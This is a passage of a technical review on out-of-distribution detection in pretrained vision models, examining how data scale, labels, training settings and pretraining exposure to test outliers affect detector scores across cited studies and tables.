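Fort and colleagues compared several networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k without captions, testing them on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 after fine-tuning and the AUROC of two scores. MLP-Mixer uses neither convolutions nor transformer attention.

| Network | Accuracy | Mahalanobis | Softmax |
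|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| BiT, wide ResNet-101 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 combined | 91.7 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned for fewer steps | 88.7 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| DINO ViT-B/16, pretrained without labels | 89.0 | 88.8 | 81.3 |

The larger BiT network classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than ViT-B/16 but was 5 points worse at detecting outliers with Mahalanobis distance and 8 points worse with softmax. Classification accuracy therefore doesn't determine how well a model detects outliers when the architecture changes. The benefit of a larger BiT also depended on the task. With CIFAR-10 as the task and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the larger BiT scored about a point lower than the smaller one using Mahalanobis distance.

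Fort and colleagues tested how much the labels contributed by including DINO, which learns from images alone. They also took a ViT pretrained with labels and stopped its fine-tuning early to match DINO's accuracy. The ViT still scored about 4 points higher with Mahalanobis distance. Fort and colleagues describe DINO as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but Adaloglou and colleagues, whose DINO models come from the same source, list them as pretrained on ImageNet itself. If that is right, DINO had seen about a tenth as many images, and the 4-point gap combines the effects of labels and data size.

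The table also has no ViT pretrained with labels on ImageNet-1k, so it can't show how much the move to ImageNet-21k added. The result that beat the earlier record by 11 points came from a different method as well as different training data.

A wider range of concepts could plausibly help a network learn features that separate unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its Mahalanobis AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance. Nothing in the training had required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. A network trained to separate 21,000 classes must learn many more distinctions, some of which will probably help it reject things outside a particular task. Adding a million photographs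 of the same three classes would do much less to make it learn them.

### The training recipe can matter more than the amount of data

Detectors can vary greatly even with the same network and the same images. In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) tested 296 base-size vision transformers on ImageNet-1k. Under many training settings, 222 were trained either on ImageNet-1k alone or on ImageNet-21k first. The other 74 were CLIP image encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k.

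The best detectors were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. With the Mahalanobis score, several of them accepted less than 30% of the NINCO outliers as in-distribution, while the CLIP-pretrained networks commonly accepted more than 90%. The CLIP-pretrained networks did better when scored by their largest logit, but in many cases CLIP pretraining gave at most a slight improvement over training on ImageNet-1k alone. CLIP had learned from almost 30 times as many images as the ImageNet-21k networks, so more images at a fixed model size don't guarantee a better detector.

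The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network, and on weight decay, which keeps its weights small. The table compares two of the ImageNet-21k networks, pretrained with the same settings except for weight decay. The last two columns give the share of outliers accepted with the Mahalanobis score. Bitterwolf and colleagues built the synthetic images alongside NINCO.

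| Weight decay in pretraining | Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k | NINCO | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 41.9 | 71.5 |
| 0.1 | learning rate 0.01 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | learning rate 0.03 | 34.1 | 48.1 |
| 0.03 | none | 58.9 | 94.5 |
| 0.03 | learning rate 0.01 | 36.3 | 47.5 |
| 0.03 | learning rate 0.03 | 36.3 | 53.8 |

The four fine-tuned networks all classified ImageNet with 83.9% to 84.5% accuracy, so accuracy doesn't identify the three that accept about half of the synthetic images. This weakness also depends on the detection score. With the largest logit as the score, all four rejected almost every synthetic image but accepted 44% to 49% of NINCO.

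Fine-tuning at the lower learning rate kept acceptance of synthetic images to 1% or less in all 14 ImageNet-21k networks with the higher weight decay. Müller and Hein suggest that higher weight decay gives the features a useful structure and that gentle fine-tuning preserves it, but they didn't test this directly.

Without fine-tuning, the ImageNet-21k networks accepted between 38.6% and 86.8% of NINCO images as in-distribution. Fine-tuning improved all of them, but the best one without fine-tuning already did better than any ImageNet-1k-only or CLIP-pretrained network in the study, with any detection score.

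Adaloglou and colleagues trained a linear probe on three frozen ImageNet-21k networks and scored images by energy. The AUROC on NINCO was 95.2% to 95.9%, while fine-tuned versions reached only 88.8% to 92.9%. This seems to contradict the result on fine-tuning, but the two are compatible because the probe is trained on ImageNet's labels to pick out the features that matter, whereas Mahalanobis on an untouched network uses all of them. Li, Lu and colleagues found that irrelevant features considerably worsen detection. On four ImageNet networks, keeping only the most useful directions raised Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, although choosing those directions required the outliers themselves. The frozen features therefore already contain much of the information needed to detect outliers, but plain Mahalanobis uses it badly.

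These probes also give the clearest evidence against explaining CLIP's performance by size alone. One of the three networks, a ConvNeXt-B, has 88 million parameters and was trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k. CLIP ViT-G has 21 times as many parameters and was trained on over 140 times as many images. With the same kind of probe and the same scoring method, ConvNeXt-B reached 95.4% on NINCO and ViT-G reached 90.4%. The difference may come from ImageNet-21k's human-checked labels or from its choice of concepts, which may well include some of the outliers.

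### More data for the same network

Adaloglou and colleagues also compared ViT-B/16 encoders pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k, CLIP's 400 million pairs and LAION-2B, using only image features on the two CIFAR tasks. The best encoder on one task was not always the best on the other. They argue that a network of this size is too small to benefit fully from two billion pairs. If so, the effects of data size and model size can't simply be added, because how much more data helps depends on the size of the network.

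A larger comparison, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), applied MCM to 51 zero-shot CLIP models. Some were trained on OpenAI's dataset and others on LAION subsets of 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs. The source of the data affected detection more than its quantity did. On three of five outlier sets, models trained on OpenAI's data detected outliers better than LAION-trained models with equal ImageNet accuracy.

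This may explain an odd result in Adaloglou and colleagues' tests. ViT-H, trained on LAION, was twice the size of OpenAI's ViT-L and used five times as many training pairs, but with MCM it accepted a larger share of outliers on plants (60.4% against 48.3%) and SUN (42.9% against 29.8%). However, Tu and colleagues report trends across many architectures and don't measure how one network's results change as its LAION subset grows.

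Newer models of the same nominal size do better than CLIP on some tasks. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2026) compares CLIP-B/16 with two newer B/16 models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. The table gives FPR95 for the best of five scores that need only class names.

| Task | CLIP | SigLIP2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 53.1 | 48.4 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.5 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
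| CIFAR-100 | 61.7 | 32.6 | 39.7 |

The newer models greatly reduced errors on CIFAR-100 but hardly changed them on ImageNet-1k. More data is one possible reason. *LR0.FM* (2025) lists 10 billion training examples for the original SigLIP, compared with 400 million for CLIP. But SigLIP2 also differs from CLIP in its training method, and it divides each image into 1,024 patches, while CLIP uses 196. PE-Core uses as many patches as CLIP, but the other differences remain. The best score also changed with the model in 7 of 13 test settings, so readers who compare models only by MCM could mistake a better match between score and model for an effect of data.

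### What larger models still miss

Scaling up could fail to improve detection either because the features lack the necessary information or because the detection score doesn't use it. Li and colleagues tried to distinguish these two problems by training a linear classifier on features of both ImageNet images and outliers, which no real detector could do. They treated its performance as the best any detector could achieve with those features.

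Across twelve models, this ceiling rose very slowly with scale on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set. Even for the largest model, a DINOv2 network pretrained on web-scale data, it stayed more than 5 points below a perfect AUROC. A linear classifier can miss outliers that a more flexible method would separate using the same features, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the remaining 5 points irreducible for any detector. The best of six ordinary scores remained well below the ceiling, mostly because the scores gave too much weight to irrelevant features. This gap shows that larger models contain useful information that standard scores don't use.

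Size also gives little protection against deliberate attack. Adaloglou and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 photographs so that CLIP ViT-G gave them features similar to those of CIFAR-100 images. People could not see the changes, but MCM's AUROC fell from 94.2% to 49.5%.

### Why accuracy and detection rise together

Better classifiers also tend to be better detectors. Adaloglou and colleagues compared 25 networks by image features alone and also measured their accuracy, classifying each test image by its 20 nearest training images. The benchmarks were ImageNet against ImageNet-O, ImageNet against NINCO, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against each other.

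Among the CLIP models, a straight line based on accuracy accounted for at least 92% of the variation in AUROC on each of the four benchmarks (R² ≥ 0.92). On CIFAR, the relationship was weaker for the networks pretrained on ImageNet, with an R² of 0.82 against 0.95 for CLIP.

Exposure to the outliers during pretraining would produce the same correlation between recognition and outlier detection as a general benefit from scale. Suppose a new web collection contains twice as many images of huskies and wolves as an old one. A model trained on it may recognise huskies better and reject wolves as outliers more often. The improvement on wolves could come from better features in general or from the additional wolf images. If the network is also larger, its size is a third possible cause.

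The two measurements are also closely related because both depend on which training images lie nearest in the same feature space. An encoder that places each husky near other huskies and away from wolves will do well on both, however it learned to do so.

Tu and colleagues found separate trends for CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data and those trained on LAION, but in Adaloglou and colleagues' tests one line fitted the models from both sources. The two studies used different outlier sets and scores, so the source of the training data may matter more when the detector compares images with text than when it compares images with each other.

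To tell the explanations apart, researchers need cases where detection changes but accuracy doesn't. Tu and colleagues found one among CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Those that had first been fine-tuned on ImageNet-12K, a broader collection of labelled images, detected outliers better on all five sets but were no more accurate. This suggests that training on a wider range of concepts can improve detection without improving accuracy on the task. But the thousands of extra categories may include some of the outliers, so the improvement could also come from having seen them.

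## How much of the test material the models had already seen

Before a model is tested on a photograph of a wolf, its training data may already have included that photograph, a near-duplicate such as a cropped copy, a different photograph of a wolf, or a caption with the word "wolf" in it. Photographs of wolves and the word "wolf" don't always appear together. For example, someone may have captioned a photograph of a wolf "our trip to Yellowstone", and the word "wolf" may appear under a picture of a film poster.

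The usual contamination checks detect only copies of the test images. Copies matter if a model has memorised particular pictures, but a detector that rejects wolves because it learned about them from thousands of other photographs would still pass.

Researchers can look for all four kinds of overlap in LAION-400M, which is public, although some of its links no longer work. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues could obtain only 377 million of its images for *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). OpenAI's own 400 million pairs are private, and *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) concludes that outsiders can't comprehensively analyze them for leakage.

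Outsiders can still make an informed guess about which concepts OpenAI's data contains. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compared how often concepts appear in four public web collections of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. The correlations between collections ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, even though their makers had filtered them very differently. A concept that is common in LAION is therefore probably common in OpenAI's data too, but we can't infer in the same way whether OpenAI's data contains a particular photograph.

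### Copies of the test images

Radford and colleagues did have access to OpenAI's data. They ran a duplicate detector on 35 test datasets and compared CLIP's accuracy on each full dataset with its accuracy on the part that had no detected copies. Nine datasets had no detected overlap. The median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%. The highest was 21.5%, for Country211, where the task is to identify the country in which a photograph was taken. The captions of the training copies often didn't mention the location, so having seen the picture would often not have given CLIP the answer.

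The overlap had little effect on accuracy. Radford and colleagues say their results closely follow earlier duplicate analyses, which found minimal changes in overall performance. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports a similar result for a network trained on labelled images without captions. Fewer than 50,000 of its 300 million training images were copies of test images, and removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely changed the results.

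Copies also seem to matter little for outlier detection. Suppose that 3.2% of the outliers in a test set have copies in the training data, and that a detector ranks all of these below every ID image. If its AUROC on the other outliers is 90%, the copies raise the overall AUROC by only about 0.3 points.

The overlap rates are uncertain because duplicate detectors make mistakes. Radford and colleagues noticed that many supposed duplicates of CIFAR-100's tiny images were pictures of other small birds or planes. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) searched three public training collections for copies of 25,417 test images. An automatic detector proposed 1,195 pairs, but manual inspection confirmed only 15 overlapping images.

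Comparing accuracy with and without the copies has another weakness, which Radford and colleagues acknowledge. The copied images may differ from the rest in subject or difficulty, which could hide or create an effect. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) calls the analysis "not rigorous" for a similar reason. The paper examines a small subset of CLIP's training data and concludes that overlap helps CLIP on naturally shifted images.

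Mayilvahanan and colleagues could measure similarity more directly because they worked with LAION. They found each test image's nearest neighbour in the training set by comparing the cosine similarity of features from a CLIP encoder. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. For ImageNet's ordinary validation images, LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 0.14% and ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 2.67%.

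The second pair of figures is relevant to Fi-ImageNet-1k, whose 655 outliers are all mislabelled validation images. At a rate of 2.67%, about 17 of them would have a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set, perhaps with the same wrong label. Nobody seems to have checked whether that rate holds for these images.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that CLIP classified drawings much better when LAION contained similar images. Accuracy was 35% on the drawings with the least similar neighbours and as high as 69% on those with duplicates. Part of this difference may come from the drawings, since a clear, conventional drawing of a dog probably has more look-alikes on the web and is easier to recognise. They later retrained CLIP without the most similar images, which is a better test of whether those images improve accuracy. These results concern images that belong to the task's classes. There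 appears to be no published search of LAION for the nearest neighbours of images in the standard outlier sets.

### Counting concepts in captions and images

To find out how often a model has met a concept, rather than a particular picture, Udandarao and colleagues compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. For classification datasets, the concepts are the class names. They then counted each concept in three steps:

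1. They extracted the nouns from every caption, reduced each to its dictionary form, and built an index from words to captions. For a name of several words, they looked up each word separately and kept the captions that contained all of them.
2. They ran an image-tagging model called RAM++ on the pictures, giving it the list of concepts and a description of each one written by GPT-4. A picture counted as showing a concept if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.7.
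3. They counted the pairs in which both the caption and the picture matched.

The wolf picture captioned "our trip to Yellowstone" would count in the second step but not in the first or third. Pairs like this, in which the picture and caption share no counted concept, made up 36.5% of YFCC-15M, which comes from Flickr, and 5.3% of LAION-400M.

The counts can be too high or too low. A caption about a lion statue by the sea would match "sea lion" in the first step, although the tagger should catch most such errors. Undercounting is harder to rule out, because Udandarao and colleagues set a strict threshold for the tagger and accepted that it would miss some images. Their list of 290 rare concepts in LAION-400M includes ladle, letter opener and Irish wolfhound, which are all ImageNet classes. No concept on the list has a count above 9,489, and the median is 97.5. Ladles are probably not that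 rare in 400 million web images.

They compared the counts with the zero-shot accuracy of ten CLIP models trained on four collections: CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M and LAION-400M. (They also studied 24 models that generate images.) Averaged over 17 classification datasets, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(count)

Each tenfold increase in a concept's count therefore adds about the same number of points, b. The trend also appeared with only the caption counts or only the image counts, and it remained after the training images most similar to the test sets were removed. The table gives percent accuracy by the number of matching pairs in the model's own training data.

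| Training data, model | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ViT-B/16 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B/16 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

The slope is steeper for the smallest collection, CC-3M. Between the third and fifth columns, a tenfold increase in the count adds about 11 points for the model trained on CC-3M and 7 points for the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M.

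The column for zero counts is the most interesting for outlier detection because it should show how CLIP handles concepts absent from its training data. Udandarao and colleagues say that accuracy is significantly lower there than for concepts with non-zero counts. That is true of the three smaller collections, but the models trained on LAION-400M do about as well on zero-count concepts as on those with one to ten matches, and the larger model does slightly better.

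One explanation is that CLIP can work out unfamiliar concepts from related ones. A model that knows many finches and can read the name "Cassin's finch" has some information about what that bird looks like. The other explanation is that these concepts were in LAION and the counting method missed them. Udandarao and colleagues leave zero-count concepts out of their main plots because of this possibility. The figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, so a count of zero is weak evidence that a model has never seen a concept.

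They also tested 40 CLIP models on new photographs of the 290 rare concepts. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 classified 37.9% of the photographs correctly, compared with 68.3% on ImageNet, and its ViT-L/14 classified 45.3% correctly, compared with 75.5%. This is consistent with concepts that are rare in LAION also being rare in OpenAI's data. However, many of the rare concepts are bird species or aircraft models, which are hard to tell apart however many examples a model has seen.

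All of these results measure how well CLIP matches an image to its correct name. MCM doesn't use the outlier's name, so a concept's frequency may not affect it in the same way. Frequency could well matter more for NegLabel, which relies on CLIP associating the names on its second list with the right images.

### The usual outlier sets

No one appears to have published a count for any of the usual outlier sets as a whole, in either LAION or OpenAI's data. The closest is a list by Udandarao and colleagues, which includes the class names of SUN397 (a benchmark built from the SUN scenes) and of the dataset behind Textures. They report results averaged over all 17 classification datasets, but they released the underlying data, so someone could extract the counts for scenes and textures.

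For now, exposure to most of these sets can only be inferred. The SUN and Places images show environments, and the 50 categories in Places include cornfield, lagoon and ocean. These words are so common that a web collection of 400 million captions almost certainly contains many examples of each.

Texture names vary more in how common they are. "Striped" is a common word, but Udandarao and colleagues list "stratified texture" among LAION's rare concepts. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* lists Textures among the datasets that share no images with CLIP's training data, though CLIP may still have seen striped objects in other images.

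The iNaturalist plants belong to 110 species. Some captions in the pretraining data probably name them, but many people who photograph a wild plant don't know what it is, so the data may contain many more pictures of these species than captions that name them.

NINCO is the most varied. Bitterwolf and colleagues took 35 of its 64 classes from a collection of species photographs, seven from Food-101 and four from Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects. They collected images for eight more from Flickr and other websites, so copies of those images could easily be in a web crawl. The classes range from donuts, which must be very common online, to the long-tailed silverfish, which presumably is not. Udandarao and colleagues counted the class names from Food-101 and Caltech-101, among other datasets, so counts should exist for up to eleven NINCO classes.

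### What the vision-only models had seen

Some vision-only baselines, like CLIP, may have seen the outliers during pretraining. Many of the strongest baselines first learned from ImageNet-21k's labels, including five of the eight image classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k alone has largely not seen the outliers, since the outlier sets are supposed to exclude its 1,000 classes.

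Like SSB-hard, the outlier sets ImageNet-O (2,000 images) and ImageNet-OOD (31,802 images) come from ImageNet-21k. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21k has therefore probably trained on the same photographs with their correct labels, though the overlap may be incomplete because some training runs leave out rare classes or hold back some images. Few people would accept this overlap in an ordinary test set. It is also much more direct exposure than any known for CLIP, which may have trained on a different photograph of the same concept with a vague caption.

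About 86% of NINCO's classes have some counterpart among ImageNet-21k's labels, although only one class comes from ImageNet-21k. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked each of the 64 classes for overlap, partly with an ImageNet-21k classifier, and divided them into groups of 9 and 55. The larger group must be the one that overlaps, because their averages for the two groups fit the overall results only in that case.

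This is surprising, because the species collection that supplied 35 of NINCO's classes was built from species absent from ImageNet-21k. At least 26 of those 35 must nevertheless be in the overlapping group. The likely reason is that ImageNet-21k often has a broader class. It has a label for fur seals, for instance, though perhaps not for the Galápagos fur seal in particular. An ImageNet-21k classifier labels 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as fur seals. Whether the model has "seen" this outlier depends on how narrowly one defines the concept. (Exposure of this kind clearly doesn't guarantee detection: with the Mahalanobis score, a similar network fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k accepted 98% of the same seals as in-distribution.)

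The same problem affects the older CIFAR results. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that ImageNet-21k models may separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 well partly because ImageNet-21k covers many of CIFAR-100's classes. CIFAR-10's classes are everyday categories too. Fort and colleagues' 2021 AUROC of 96% therefore came from a model that had probably learned labels for the outliers.

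DINOv2 learned without labels or captions, but its makers chose training images that resembled those in existing datasets. To build the collection, called LVD-142M, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023, *DINOv2*) started with about 1.2 billion images from web pages and removed duplicates. They then retrieved the four nearest web images for each photograph in ImageNet-21k, which they call ImageNet-22k, and the 32 nearest for each photograph in ImageNet-1k. For smaller datasets, they grouped the web images into 100,000 clusters and drew up to one million images from the clusters that matched the dataset.

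DINOv2's training set, LVD-142M, also includes all 14.2 million images from ImageNet-21k. Together with the 56.8 million images retrieved for ImageNet-21k and the 41.0 million retrieved for ImageNet-1k, these make up 79% of the dataset. DINOv2 was trained without labels, but most of its training images were chosen for their resemblance to ImageNet.

For each of the smaller datasets, including Textures, SUN397, Food-101 and Caltech-101, Oquab and colleagues added a million similar web images. Food-101 and Caltech-101 supplied eleven of NINCO's classes. The team did not search for images resembling iNaturalist or Places, but plants and landscapes presumably entered the training data through ImageNet-21k and SUN397.

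DINOv2's developers removed web images that looked too similar to the datasets they planned to evaluate it on. This kept copies of those datasets' images out of the training set, but not other pictures of the same concepts, which the retrieval step was designed to find. The filter also doesn't help with ImageNet-O, ImageNet-OOD or SSB-hard, because their images are part of ImageNet-21k, all of which is in the training set. The low FPR95 of 8.9% that Zhao and colleagues reported for DINOv2 on NINCO and ImageNet-O was therefore measured partly on images it had trained on.

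The table compares exposure for the main families of pretrained model. "Probable" marks an inference from the kind of data involved.

| Outlier set | ImageNet-21k classifiers | DINOv2 | CLIP trained on LAION-400M | OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training data* | 14 million labelled photographs | 142 million images, no labels or captions | 400 million captioned images | 400 million captioned images |
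| iNaturalist plants | labels probable for some species or broader groups | unlabelled plants probable | images probable, captions less certain | images probable, captions less certain |
| SUN | labels probable for some scenes | a million similar images, unlabelled | captioned; related counts exist but not published separately | captioned examples probable |
| Places | labels probable for some scenes | unlabelled scenes probable | captioned examples probable | captioned examples probable |
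| Textures | labels probable for objects, not for patterns | a million similar images, unlabelled | captioned; counts exist but not published separately | captioned examples probable; no copies detected |
| NINCO | labels for about 55 of 64 classes, some broader | the same classes, unlabelled | captioned examples probable for most classes | captioned examples probable for most classes |
| ImageNet-O, ImageNet-OOD, SSB-hard | labels, probably for the test images themselves | the test images themselves, unlabelled | captioned examples probable | captioned examples probable |

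## Whether earlier exposure helps or harms detection

Most of the models in the table above were probably exposed to most of the outliers during pretraining. In the earlier example, the classes are breeds of cat and dog, and the outlier is a wolf. Exposure helps if pretraining placed wolves in their own region of the model's feature space, well away from the dogs. A detector can then reject wolves because they lie far from every class on the list.

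Exposure can also harm detection. A model may learn a lot about wolves without learning that they belong together. It might place a wolf in snow near the huskies, a wolf behind a fence near other zoo animals, and a cartoon wolf near other cartoons. A classifier for cat and dog breeds trained on these features would have boundaries that were not fitted to wolves. Some wolves may land deep inside the husky region, where the classifier assigns high confidence.

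A compact region doesn't guarantee rejection, though. If all the wolves sit inside the husky region, the detector accepts them all. Something like this may have happened with the Galápagos fur seals described earlier, 98% of which passed as in-distribution (ID) although the network had probably learned a label for fur seals. A model trained without wolves is no easier to predict. It might treat them as ordinary huskies, or give them unusual features that a distance score easily rejects.

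### Outliers from the pretraining classes

The most direct study of this question is *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, which uses the term "PT-OOD" for outliers that resemble the pretraining data in appearance and content. The researchers froze networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k and trained a linear probe for a smaller task such as CIFAR-10. Their main outlier set was ImageNet-30, test photographs from 30 of ImageNet's classes, minus any that overlap with the task. The networks had trained on many other photographs of the same classes, but not on these.

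Some of the networks had learned ImageNet's labels. Others, including BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2, had learned from the same images without labels, mostly by matching altered versions of each picture. The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks with CIFAR-10 as the task. The last three columns give AUROC with the softmax score. The iNaturalist plants and SUN scenes are outliers that fall outside ImageNet's classes.

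| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Plants | SUN | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, with labels | 90.73 | 87.31 | 89.85 | 95.77 |
| BYOL | 92.15 | 83.63 | 88.40 | 86.02 |
| SwAV | 91.93 | 87.45 | 88.69 | 81.05 |
| MoCo v2 | 90.42 | 73.79 | 78.69 | 69.39 |
| CLIP | 87.92 | 68.65 | 65.92 | 61.06 |

On ImageNet-30, the network pretrained with labels beat MoCo v2 by 26 points and CLIP by 35. Classification accuracy doesn't explain these gaps, because BYOL and SwAV classified CIFAR-10 better than the label-pretrained network but were worse at detecting the ImageNet outliers. The pattern was the same for small vision transformers, which scored 98.16% when pretrained with labels and about 80% when pretrained with two methods that don't use them. With CIFAR-100 as the task, MoCo v2 fell to 49.23%, no better than guessing.

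The researchers attribute the difference to how each kind of training arranges the outlier classes. Training with labels pulls images of the same class together, such as acorns or alligators, so each class stays concentrated and tends to remain outside the boundaries drawn for CIFAR-10. Without labels, training does not pull them together by class, so acorns scatter and some cross those boundaries. The paper illustrates this with a diagram because the usual feature plots do not show the boundaries, so the scatter is inferred from the detection results.

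Two of the paper's other results fit this account poorly. A method called DICE, which removes the weaker contributions to the probe's outputs, raised SwAV's AUROC on ImageNet-30 from 81.05% to 98.60%, only a point below the labelled network with the same method. If SwAV had scattered acorns throughout the CIFAR-10 regions, such a simple change to the probe should not have recovered almost all of them. (MoCo v2 did remain well behind, at 86.80%.)

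The second result comes from fine-tuning the whole network on CIFAR-10 instead of training only a probe. MoCo v2 then reached 93.04%, compared with 97.09% for the labelled network. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning erased what the networks had learned about the outliers. But they also say the labelled network benefited from having learned the outlier classes, so losing that information should have made it worse. Instead, it improved by 1.3 points. Fine-tuning may have rearranged the features around CIFAR-10's classes.

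### What the comparison holds fixed

All four ImageNet networks had trained on the outlier classes, so comparing them on ImageNet-30 shows the effect of the training method, with exposure roughly constant. To see an effect of exposure, we have to compare different outlier sets on the same network.

The network pretrained with labels detected ImageNet-30 better than plants and SUN scenes, by 6 to 8 points. SwAV detected ImageNet-30 worse than the other two sets, also by 6 to 8 points, and MoCo v2 did so by 4 to 9. BYOL's result on ImageNet-30 fell between its results on the other two. A difference in difficulty alone should have shifted every network's results in the same direction, so the opposite shifts suggest that earlier exposure helps this kind of detector when pretraining uses labels and can harm it when pretraining doesn't.

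This is only suggestive, because the paper doesn't test a network that learned from labels but never saw the 30 outlier classes. Training a ResNet-50 on the other 970 classes would provide that comparison and take fairly little compute.

CLIP's results are harder to interpret because the researchers assume it was trained on so much of the web that nearly all natural photographs are familiar to it, which leaves no unfamiliar ones for comparison. CLIP also trailed the labelled network by 19 to 24 points on plants, Places and SUN. That network had no labels for these sets, so outlier labels can't explain the gap there, though they might explain why it was larger on ImageNet-30.

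With Caltech-101 as the task, training the rival model on labels for the outlier classes did not seem to widen its lead over CLIP. CLIP trailed by 11 points on outliers from ImageNet's classes, which the rival had learned, and by 13 to 18 points on plants, Places and SUN, which it had not. CLIP's weakness may therefore have more to do with the probe or the softmax score than with exposure.

The researchers also compared OpenAI's CLIP-B/16 with an OpenCLIP model of the same size, using CIFAR-100 as the task. The OpenCLIP model was trained on LAION-2B, which has five times as many image-text pairs as OpenAI's dataset and probably many more pictures of the outlier concepts. It did better on all five outlier sets, by 5.5 to 12 points. The datasets differ in other ways too, but if exposure were the main cause of CLIP's weakness, more of it should have made the results worse.

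### Blurred images and ordinary photographs

As a remedy, the paper proposes applying the nearest-neighbour score to the frozen features instead of scoring the probe's outputs. The table gives AUROC for the softmax score, then for nearest neighbours. ImageNet-20-O is a similar outlier set with 20 ImageNet classes.

| Task | Outliers | Labelled ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-30 | 95.77 / 99.99 | 69.39 / 100.00 | 61.06 / 98.87 |
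| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.31 / 81.55 | 84.84 / 76.97 | not given |
| Food-101 | ImageNet-30 | 93.57 / 99.94 | 68.66 / 99.77 | not given |
| Caltech-101 | ImageNet-20-O | 97.52 / 97.93 | 85.36 / 96.36 | 86.37 / 90.36 |

Image quality probably explains much of the near-perfect results in the first row. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and the researchers enlarged them to 224, which blurred them. ImageNet photographs are sharp at that size. A nearest-neighbour detector could separate the two by sharpness alone, without recognising the objects in them. When the outliers came from CIFAR-100 and were equally blurred, nearest neighbours did worse than softmax on both networks.

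The Food-101 and Caltech-101 tasks avoid this problem because they use ordinary photographs. Nearest neighbours still did extremely well on Food-101, but pictures of dishes differ plainly in content from most of ImageNet-30. Caltech-101 is a better test because its images, like those in ImageNet-30, mostly show objects. Switching to nearest neighbours improved CLIP by 4 points on Caltech-101, compared with 38 points on CIFAR-10. CLIP's frozen features contain information about the outliers that the softmax score misses, but the CIFAR-10 result greatly overstates how much.

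Differences in sharpness could affect the probe's scores too. With CIFAR-100 as the task, the energy score gave MoCo v2 an AUROC of 34.94%, so the outliers usually scored as more familiar than the ID images. Sharp photographs may produce stronger activations than blurred ones, and energy depends on the overall level of the outputs. Sharpness can't be the only cause, since MoCo v2 also did poorly on Food-101 with softmax.

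(A score called ViM, which combines the probe's outputs with the image features, did well on both kinds of outlier. With CIFAR-10 as the task, it reached 100% on ImageNet-30 and about 90% on CIFAR-100 for all four ImageNet networks.)

These details help explain why CLIP's 61.06% is so much lower than the 92.3% that Ming and colleagues averaged with the energy score, using a CLIP probe on ImageNet-1k. With softmax, the same probe averaged 82.0% on plants, SUN, Places and textures, and the Caltech-101 probe averaged about 78% on the first three. Most of the gap disappears when both tasks use ordinary photographs and the same score, even though the encoders differ.

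The number of classes doesn't seem to be the reason, at least not on its own, because MoCo v2 did worse with CIFAR-100's 100 classes than with CIFAR-10's ten. Exposure can't be the reason either, because any exposure CLIP's encoder had to plants and landscapes came before anyone chose a task. The same exposure is therefore compatible with both a very poor detector and a good one.

### Outliers with and without a labelled counterpart

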